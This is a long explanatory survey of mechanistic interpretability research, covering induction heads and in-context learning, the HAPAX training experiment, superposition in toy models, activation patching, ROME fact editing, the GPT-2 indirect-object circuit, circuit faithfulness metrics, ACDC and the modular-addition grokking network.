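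The result was different for Olsson's measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent contradiction arose because researchers used the term "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

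One can reasonably object to how they separated the heads. Olsson's broader claim was that some induction heads also do abstract work, so she would have expected some heads to score highly on both measures. The heads they spared were therefore the ones most likely to support her claim. But function-vector heads that scored low on induction also proved important, and her claim does not cover them.

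Crosbie and Shutova also tested the heads without removing them, by only stopping them from attending to tokens that followed similar ones. Accuracy in the letter task still fell to 65.3 per cent with 1 per cent of heads affected. This result is harder to assign to one side, because the labels in these prompts follow colons, so the block also hid the labels from those heads at the final colon. A head that identified the task in some other way would probably have needed the labels too.

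### Training a model not to copy

Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. This suggested a weaker version of the original claim, in which models first learn to copy and then develop a more effective mechanism from the same heads. They acknowledged that the heads might instead have served several functions all along.

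Testing that idea required a model that had hardly learned to copy. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained one with a billion parameters at Northeastern University for *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. Whenever two consecutive tokens repeated a pair from earlier in the text, they left the second token out of the loss, so training did not reward the model for predicting it by induction. This excluded 31.7 per cent of the training tokens. They called the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

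| Measure | Normal training | HAPAX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever scored above 0.8 on prefix matching | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy on 34 few-shot tasks that copying alone should not solve | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with no example sharing the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A third model ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, and repeated sequences just as well as the normal model did, so the effect did not come from having fewer tokens to learn from. The HAPAX model never went through the phase change, but it began to solve the few-shot tasks at about the same time as the normal model.

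The experiment also shows that the phase change reported in 2022 was real but was mostly the point at which models learned to copy. In the HAPAX model, the original score, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, got worse during training even as few-shot ability appeared. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the score using only tokens that induction could not predict, the sudden jump disappeared from the normal model as well.

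The HAPAX experiment is the best evidence against the idea that few-shot learning depends on the phase change, because it alters training instead of damaging a finished model. However, the main comparison used only one training run of each kind, and accuracy was low in both models. Extra runs and a model with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. HAPAX also weakened copying without eliminating it, so a few induction heads, or weak ones, might still help a model learn the rest of its few-shot abilities.

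### What remains of the claim

Induction heads cause in-context learning in the sense Olsson and her colleagues measured. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) altered the training data to change how strongly the heads formed. Suppressing them worsened a version of the 2022 score, and strengthening them improved it. Given the HAPAX result, this is better evidence for a link with copying than for one with few-shot learning in general.

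Induction heads also matter for some patterns that researchers construct from random-looking tokens. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicting no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but still beat chance, so it had some other way to predict part of the sequence.

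The importance of a single induction head varies even among small models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight open models it examined, but removing the strongest one clearly affected copying in only some of them and had little effect in the GPT-2 family. Backup heads like those in the London experiment could explain why removal sometimes had little effect. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did at least as much damage as removing the head, a result that the attention-only models of 2022, which had no MLP layers, could not have shown.

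The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models has not held up for few-shot tasks, though it is closer to the truth for long texts. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) removed either induction heads or function-vector heads, leaving the other kind in place, and measured the loss across 4,096 tokens. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more damage early in the text, but the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. Models that gained layers during training, or used the same layers repeatedly, relied on induction heads more than an ordinary model did, including for few-shot tasks. How much a model relies on each kind of head therefore depends partly on how it is built and trained, and a result from one design may not apply to another.

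## Why one neuron responds to many things, 2022

Anthropic's researchers could work out much of what an attention head does from its weights, but they had made little progress with the MLP layers, where most neurons had no single meaning. In 2022 the team first tried to train language models with clearer neurons, then investigated why neurons with several meanings form. Its explanation developed the idea of *superposition*, which Olah's team had suggested in 2020. In this account, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The team demonstrated this in very small networks but had only indirect evidence for large ones.

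### Making neurons compete

In June, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of the MLP layers. The usual function, GELU, is roughly x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so each neuron's output depends only on its own input. The new one, SoLU, uses a softmax over the whole layer instead:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

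Four neurons with inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 then have outputs of about 3.8, 0, 0 and 0, so a feature with its own neuron passes almost unchanged. Four inputs of 1 become four outputs of 0.25, so a feature spread over several neurons shrinks. The team hoped this would push features to line up with single neurons.

To test it, three of the researchers looked at 60 neurons from each model without knowing which kind of model they came from. They spent a minute or two on the texts that most activated each neuron, and called the neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 to 60 per cent. With 64 layers it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance.

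With the new models, the team got its first real view of the early MLP layers. Three neurons there responded to the word "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, a neuron that responded to base64, a way of writing data as random-looking letters and digits, also raised the logits of base64-like tokens.

But SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The team recovered the loss by adding another layer normalisation after SoLU, but later concluded that this step probably let features spread across many neurons again. Normalisation divides by the spread of the activations, so when no neuron dominates, it scales up the small outputs. One researcher sorted about a thousand texts for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". The neuron's weak activations were much more often unrelated to either word after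 the normalisation than before it. He knew which texts were which, so he may have been biased, but the effect was large.

Elhage and colleagues took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since it came once the model could spread features over neurons again. But the normalisation may simply have made training easier, which was why they had added it. They also later lost confidence in their measure, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active.

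### Five features in two dimensions

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so nobody can check how it stores them. For *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), published in September, the team therefore invented the features. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, the *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, fewer than n, and tries to restore it:

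h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column Wᵢ of the table W is the direction that stores feature i, and Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Training minimises

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over inputs and features,

where Iᵢ is the feature's importance. The entry of WᵀW for features i and j is Wᵢ · Wⱼ, which is 0 if the two directions are perpendicular. Otherwise an active feature j changes the output for feature i, and the team called this *interference*.

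A network with two dimensions for five features of different importance stored more of them as sparsity increased. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon.

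Suppose the pentagon's five feature directions are arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart, and the model has no bias. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, each output before ReLU is the cosine of the angle between that output's arrow and the arrow for feature 1.

| Feature | Angle | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 (neighbours) | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 |
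| 3 and 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |

The two neighbours appear slightly active when they aren't, which gives a squared error of 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19. Without ReLU, the two values of −0.81 would also add to the error, raising it to 1.5. A linear network therefore never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

The output is less accurate when two features are active. If neighbours 1 and 2 both have the value 1, each comes out as 1.31. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, each comes out as 0.19. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, comes out as 0.62, so anyone reading the output would pick the wrong feature.

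The same arithmetic gives the average squared error for each arrangement, if all features are equally important and each active one has the value 1:

| Arrangement | One active | Two active | All five active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two features stored at right angles | 0.60 | 1.20 | 3 |
| Four stored as opposite pairs | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Five stored as a pentagon | 0.19 | 0.94 | 5 |

When all five features are active, the arrows of the pentagon cancel and every output is 0, so dropping three features is better. At 90 per cent sparsity, however, only about 8 per cent of inputs have two or more active features, so interference between them rarely matters.

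A negative bias can remove the remaining interference between neighbours. With a squared length of 1.45 for each arrow and a bias of −0.45, an input of 1 for feature 1 gives exactly 1 for that feature and 0 for the others. But an input of 0.5 gives only 0.28. Training produced a slightly negative bias.

### Storing a feature or dropping it

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose the first has importance 1, the second has a lower importance I, and each is active with probability p = 1 − S. The network can drop the second feature or store it in the opposite direction to the first. Without a bias, the expected losses are

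dropped: I · p/3

stored: (1 + I) · p²/6.

The second loss contains p² because the features interfere only when both are active, so it shrinks faster than the first as they become rarer. Storing both features gives the lower loss when p is below 2I/(1 + I). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, this means p must be below about 18 per cent. At the threshold, the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1 instead of growing gradually, which the team called a *phase change*.

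The team had compared only a few arrangements by formula. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case exactly and found another arrangement. When both features are important and often active, it is best to store them in the same direction, which confuses the two. He also found that one of the transitions was gradual, so not all of the switches between arrangements are abrupt. Researchers at Redwood found that the boundaries changed substantially with the activation function. The Redwood researchers, McGrath and two researchers at OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results.

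In larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the team measured the share of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. For a pentagon this is 1/(1 + 0.19 + 1.31), or 2/5. The measured shares clustered at a few such fractions, including 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle and 1/2 for an opposite pair. The problem resembles one in physics, in which electrons on a sphere settle as far apart as they can.

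Elhage's team thought these shapes might be "too elegant to be true" of real networks, where features differ in importance and occur together. When the team made some features always occur together, the network stored them at right angles when possible and side by side otherwise. When features never occurred together, the network stored them in opposite directions.

### From directions to neurons

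The pentagon doesn't explain mixed neurons. Its two dimensions have no ReLU, so neither axis has a special meaning, as in the residual stream. To study mixed neurons, the team needed a hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a task that required them.

It chose the absolute value, which two neurons can compute exactly for one feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

With this method, 40 neurons can handle 20 features. The team gave a 40-neuron network 100 features of decreasing importance. When the features were always active, every neuron responded to a single feature. When they were active 1 per cent of the time, some neurons still responded to a single important feature, while others responded to many unimportant ones. At 0.1 per cent, every neuron responded to a mix of features. The network still computed useful approximations, so superposition can support at least one simple calculation as well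 as storage.

This matched what researchers had seen in real networks. InceptionV1 has more mixed neurons in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than edges, and its car feature is spread over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. But the team already knew these facts when it designed the model, so they support it less than a successful prediction would have.

The toy networks also suggested a cause of adversarial examples. If features overlap, an attacker can change one output by making many small changes to other features. Vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) studies this link in the same kind of network. It treats positive overlaps as the harmful ones, as in the pentagon, where ReLU removes the negative values.

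### Where the idea came from

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea that one neuron may respond to several features back to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1981. Hinton and others studied *distributed representations*, in which many neurons together represent each thing. The term covers two different ideas. A network that has to represent 16 objects, with four shapes in four colours, could use one neuron per object. A distributed representation could instead use four neurons for shape and four for colour, or only four neurons in a binary code with 2⁴ combinations. Separate shape and colour neurons give each of the eight independent features its own neuron, while the binary code has fewer neurons than features, as in superposition.

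Mathematicians had studied a similar problem called *compressed sensing*, in which a long list of numbers, most of them 0, is recovered from a few measurements. To recover any list of n numbers with at most k nonzero, the number of measurements must grow at least in proportion to k · log(n/k). The team used this result to calculate an upper bound on how much superposition its networks could have. Compressed sensing algorithms can search at length for the best solution, but a toy network has only one multiplication and a ReLU.

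The closest precedent came from work on word embeddings. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had proposed that the embedding of a word with several senses is a sum of vectors, one for each sense. The embedding of "bank", for example, would combine a financial vector with a river vector. The first version of *Toy Models of Superposition* left this work out, but a later version cites it as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that the team knew of.

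### Three ways out

The team cared about superposition partly because of safety. To show that a model contains no circuit for deceiving people, researchers would need a complete list of its features, and with superposition they can't get one by listing neurons. Elhage and colleagues proposed three remedies:

- *Train models without superposition.* In the toy networks, a penalty on the sum of the hidden activations was enough, but it increased the loss. Since language models appear to have a great many rare features, the cost there could be large. The team thought mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each input, might reduce the cost.
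- *Find the directions afterwards.* Researchers leave an ordinary model alone and search its activations for a long list of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. This doesn't harm the model, but nobody knows how many directions to look for, and the computation is enormous.
- *Combine the two.* Researchers train a model with less superposition and then search for the directions that remain.

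SoLU had been an attempt at the first approach. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer pursued it further in toy networks, and found that with enough neurons a network could sometimes have one feature per neuron without performing worse. But most later work used sparse autoencoders to search for directions in ordinary models. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the company Conjecture tried sparse autoencoders soon after "Toy Models of Superposition" appeared. They recovered almost exactly the features they had put into artificial data, but their first results on a small language model were inconclusive.

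### Mixed neurons without superposition

Superposition inevitably produces neurons that respond to several features, but such neurons can also occur without it. Suppose two neurons store two features in the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by overlapping directions from which the features can still be recovered, and leaves neurons out of the definition.

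Features can also end up on the same neuron by accident. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), Victor Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen even when a network has enough neurons for every feature. The cause is the random weights at the start of training, which may push two features onto the same neuron. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron. A larger model would not necessarily prevent this, but different starting weights or a different training method might. It is unclear how much of the mixing in real language models is accidental.

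### Features that are not single directions

The toy model assumes that each feature has one direction and that the network adds these directions together, each scaled by how active its feature is. Researchers call this the *linear representation hypothesis*. The best-known support comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to that for "queen".

A transformer trained to predict moves in random legal games of Othello provided a harder test of the idea that networks store features as directions. A small nonlinear network could recover the board from the transformer's activations, but a linear one couldn't, which suggested that the transformer didn't store the board as directions. Olah argued that it might be using directions for different features. Nanda then found directions that recorded whether a piece belonged to the player about to move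 or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. When he changed the activations along these directions, the transformer predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

This is good evidence because Olah made his prediction when the results pointed the other way. It also shows that the hypothesis is hard to refute, since a failed search for a direction may only mean that researchers looked for the wrong feature.

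Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues reported a clearer exception in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do the months. Changing a model's position on the circle affected its answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Neither of the circle's two axes means anything alone, so it is hard to defend the hypothesis by counting them as two features. Listing seven separate directions, one per day, would leave out the order that makes the arithmetic possible. *Mechanistic?* (2024) also points to studies in which concepts combine nonlinearly, depending on the structure of the text, so adding up fixed directions would not describe them.

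### Interference that carries information

In the toy model, overlap between features is mostly noise for ReLU to remove. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap can help when features occur together. If two neighbours in the pentagon were nearly always active together, each would add 0.31 to the other's output when the other was present, so shorter arrows could store both. Networks trained on such data arranged their features in clusters of related meaning and in cycles, as language models do. In the original experiments, related features had already ended up side by side, but only when the model ran out of space.

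*Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental overlap from overlap that reflects a relation between concepts. In its example, features for a hand game overlap with one another and so do features for a coin, but the two groups don't overlap. Treating each feature as an independent direction would discard this structure.

Unwanted overlap also makes the weights harder to interpret. In the pentagon, WᵀW connects each feature to its neighbours with a weight of 0.31, although the ideal network would have no connection there. Someone who had only the weights might mistake this connection for part of the algorithm. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such weights a central obstacle to explaining a whole model and the main reason Anthropic turned to explaining a model's behaviour on one input at a time.

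Theoretical work has also distinguished storing features from computing with them. According to Shi and colleagues, for some families of yes-or-no tasks, a network needs a wider layer to compute every task than to only store the answers. The number of features a layer can store may therefore be a poor guide to how many an MLP layer can compute.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues made the most direct challenge to the search for directions. They found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do, and they traced circuits through the neurons directly. The result is compatible with superposition, because a circuit can involve few neurons even if each has several meanings. But it weakens the argument that researchers have to replace neurons with other units before they can find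 circuits in a language model.

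## Circuits found by other groups, 2022 to 2023

While Anthropic's researchers investigated superposition, other groups traced circuits through language models, mostly using whole attention heads and MLP layers as the units. This let them study a model's behaviour without first interpreting every neuron. Their main tool was *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. It led to a detailed account of how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence, and to a long debate about how to evaluate such accounts.

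### Swapping activations between two sentences

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used patching to study gender bias. In their example, a model that has read "The nurse said that" gives "she" a probability of 22.4 per cent and "he" 3.1 per cent. After "The man said that", the figures are 2.4 and 31.5 per cent, so the ratio of "he" to "she" rises from 0.14 to 13.1. To measure one neuron's part in this, they took three steps:

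1. They ran the model on the "man" sentence and saved the neuron's activation at "man".
2. They ran it on the "nurse" sentence, but put the saved activation in place of the neuron's own activation at "nurse".
3. They compared the new ratio with 0.14.

Patching a neuron's activation between two sentences that differ in one word isolates the neuron's effect on the difference that word makes to the output. If the patch doubled the ratio, the doubling would be due to that neuron alone. Silencing the neuron would show only that it affects the output somehow.

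On sentences that required GPT-2 small to identify whom a pronoun referred to, patching ten attention heads had as much effect as patching all 144. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect.

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) copied vectors between examples to test whether BERT, a Google language model, followed a proposed algorithm. They had trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Holding flowers implies holding plants, but "not" reverses this, so not holding plants implies not holding flowers. The algorithm works out the relation between the two nouns and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". If some vector in BERT stores the relation between the nouns, replacing it with the vector from another example should change BERT's answer exactly when the two examples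 have different relations.

They tried about 7 million swaps, one for every pair of their 2,678 examples, at the most promising of 36 places in the network. In one group of 98 examples, every swap had the predicted result. A group that large would almost never arise by chance, but it contains under 4 per cent of the examples. They concluded that BERT followed the algorithm at least partially, and noted that they had not searched for the largest possible group.

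### Where a model stores a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) made patching much better known. Meng, Bau and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time. They called this *causal tracing*.

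Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered as much as 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject and attention heads later copy them to the end of the prompt.

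To test this, they changed the weights of one MLP layer with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the layer's output weights W as a lookup table that turns a key k, which stands for the subject, into a value v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers find a value v* that makes "Paris" likely and set

new W = W + (v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*),

where k* is the key for "Space Needle" and C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying the new table by k* gives exactly v*, while the formula keeps the change for other keys as small as possible. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. But ordinary training of one layer on the new fact managed 99.6 per cent, so this score is weak evidence that the tracing was right.

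In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

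ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little for other editing methods and other measures of success. This is probably because an edited layer adds its new answer to the residual stream, where it can outweigh the old answer regardless of where the old answer came from. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer *can* supply a fact, but is poor evidence that it did so before the edit.

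### A circuit that picks the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), most of them at Redwood Research, explained how GPT-2 small performs a whole task instead of a single step. The task, *indirect object identification* (IOI), is to complete sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". GPT-2 small ranks the correct name, here "Mary", above the other in 99.3 per cent of cases. The average gap between the two logits is 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other.

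A person could solve it by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that is left. To find out how the model does it, the team worked backwards from the output with *path patching*. This takes a head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names but inserts it along only one route, for example straight to the logits or to another head's queries. The team found 26 heads in seven classes:

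| Class of head | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token | word after first "John" | first "John" | records that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | signals a repeat and its position |
| Induction | second "John" | word after first "John" | gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | final "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
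| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | replaces the name movers if they are missing |

The duplicate-token and induction heads mainly supply information about position. When the team patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with altered position signals, performance fell by at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching in outputs from a sentence with a different name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. Induction heads therefore do something other than complete repeated text here, and the team did not work out how they do it.

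Surprisingly, removing all three name movers lowered the logit gap by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. The team guessed that these backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

They then scored the circuit on three criteria. F(M) is the full model's average logit gap, and F(C) is the average gap when the output of every head outside the circuit is replaced by that head's average over the three-name sentences.

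- *Faithfulness* asks whether the circuit performs like the model. The difference |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the gap.
- *Completeness* asks whether circuit and model still agree after losing the same set of heads K. The difference |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| was small for random sets and for whole classes, but a deliberate search found sets where it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original gap.
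- *Minimality* asks whether every head is needed. For each head, the team found a set K such that removing the head as well as K changed the gap by at least 1 per cent of its original size.

The circuit failed the hardest test of completeness. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the full model more closely than the team's circuit did, coming within 0.1. But the simpler circuit did worse than the team's when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, so faithfulness alone was not enough to choose between the two. The team's circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, although removing all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task.

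The team used the explanation to predict when the model would fail. If the model works by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. The team added a sentence about Mary, such as one saying that she had a good day, between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra "John" in the same place lowered the error rate to 0.4 per cent. The team conceded that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

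### What the 87 per cent depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads gave a median score well above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. This troubled them because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections. Replacing outputs with those from another sentence, instead of with an average, lowered the score.

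The circuit's score even depends on whether the logit gaps are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit gaps on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.05, or 98 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 per cent and 1,000 per cent, which average 538 per cent. In the real data, some sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

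Part of the disagreement is about what the circuit should explain. Replacing outputs with their average over sentences about people keeps the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Setting outputs to zero destroys that information, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Miller and colleagues concluded that a set of sentences has no single best circuit until researchers specify how they will remove the rest of the model.

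*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and others at Redwood proposed in 2022, is a stricter test of an explanation. Researchers state what information each part of the circuit carries, then replace each part's activation with one from any input that agrees on that information. If the duplicate-token heads carry only a position, for example, the replacement can come from any sentence with the repeat in the same place. The explanation passes if the model still performs well after all the replacements. Causal scrubbing exposed gaps in the simple account of induction heads. It treats every path through the model separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it often takes too much computation to use.

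### Searching for circuits automatically

Wang's team had found its circuit by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for connections. It starts at the output and works back to the input. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from an altered prompt and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. If the extra change is below a chosen threshold, the algorithm permanently removes the connection.

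"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates part of the search for circuits. ACDC replaces the activation passing through a connection with its value on an altered prompt, and removes the connection if the model's output barely changes. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. People still have to choose the task and the altered prompts, and to work out what the remaining parts do.

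The results also varied with the altered prompts, the measure of change and, in one case, the order of the search. Order can matter when connections are redundant, because if either of two can do a job, the algorithm can safely remove the one it tries first and will then keep the other.

ACDC did poorly on two tiny transformers whose weights came from a written program, so the correct circuits were known. Miller and colleagues traced the poor results to the reference circuits used for scoring. In one model, the reference circuit included a connection that carries only word positions, which are the same for every input, so swapping activations between inputs could not reveal it. When the reference circuits matched what swapping activations can detect, ACDC and two rival methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

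Most papers on circuit-finding methods had tested them on only one or two tasks and models. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) compares them across a range of both. It measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and summarises the resulting curve, so finding small circuits that work improves a method's score. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues described a competition built on MIB in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). They reported notable gains from combining several search methods, though only three teams entered the circuit-finding part.

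Researchers in 2026 have questioned faithfulness itself as the main score:

- *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a score for the damage done by removing the circuit, since backup parts may let the model manage without it.
- *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares a circuit's answers with the model's own, including its mistakes. A circuit that is right where the model is wrong does not explain the model.
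- *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) looks for pairs of equally large circuits in which faithfulness favours the one that performs worse on new examples.

Famous circuits have also become poor tests for AI systems that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 describing the IOI circuit from memory and wrongly crediting it to Anthropic.

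### Addition on a circle

Researchers can set a stricter standard for very small models and try to explain everything the network does. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from 0 after 112, much as 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock.

The network places each number on a circle and adds angles. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with the school identities

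cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle for c. This is 1 for the right answer, but also 0.87 for its neighbours. To separate them, the network adds up scores from several circles on which the numbers advance by different steps. A second clock with steps of 150 degrees would already help:

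| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30-degree steps | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| 150-degree steps | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The real network used five circles, and five cosine terms, one per circle, explained 95 per cent of the variation in its logits. Removing any of the five step sizes, or *frequencies*, from the logits made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent. This is strong evidence because it covers every possible input and shows that the leftover parts were slightly harmful.

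The team had chosen this task to study *grokking*. The network trained on 30 per cent of the possible sums and soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly learned them too. Because the team knew the algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training, using two *progress measures*. *Restricted loss* is the network's error when only the five frequencies are kept in its output, and *excluded loss* is its error on the training examples when only those five are removed.

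For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was starting to rely on the circles, although its ordinary test loss hardly changed. It lost the memorised answers only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when test accuracy jumped. *Weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly during training, drove the change because the circles need smaller weights than memorising does.

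The team could define these measures only because it had already explained the finished network, and it could not use them to predict when the jump would come. The explanation has still led to useful work. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and others treated grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one, and correctly predicted new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general rule loses it when trained further on too few examples.

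### A second way to add

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can add differently. Their *Pizza* algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. The direction of this midpoint depends on the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the numbers are. The score for answer c becomes

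|cos((A − B)/2)| · cos(A + B − C).

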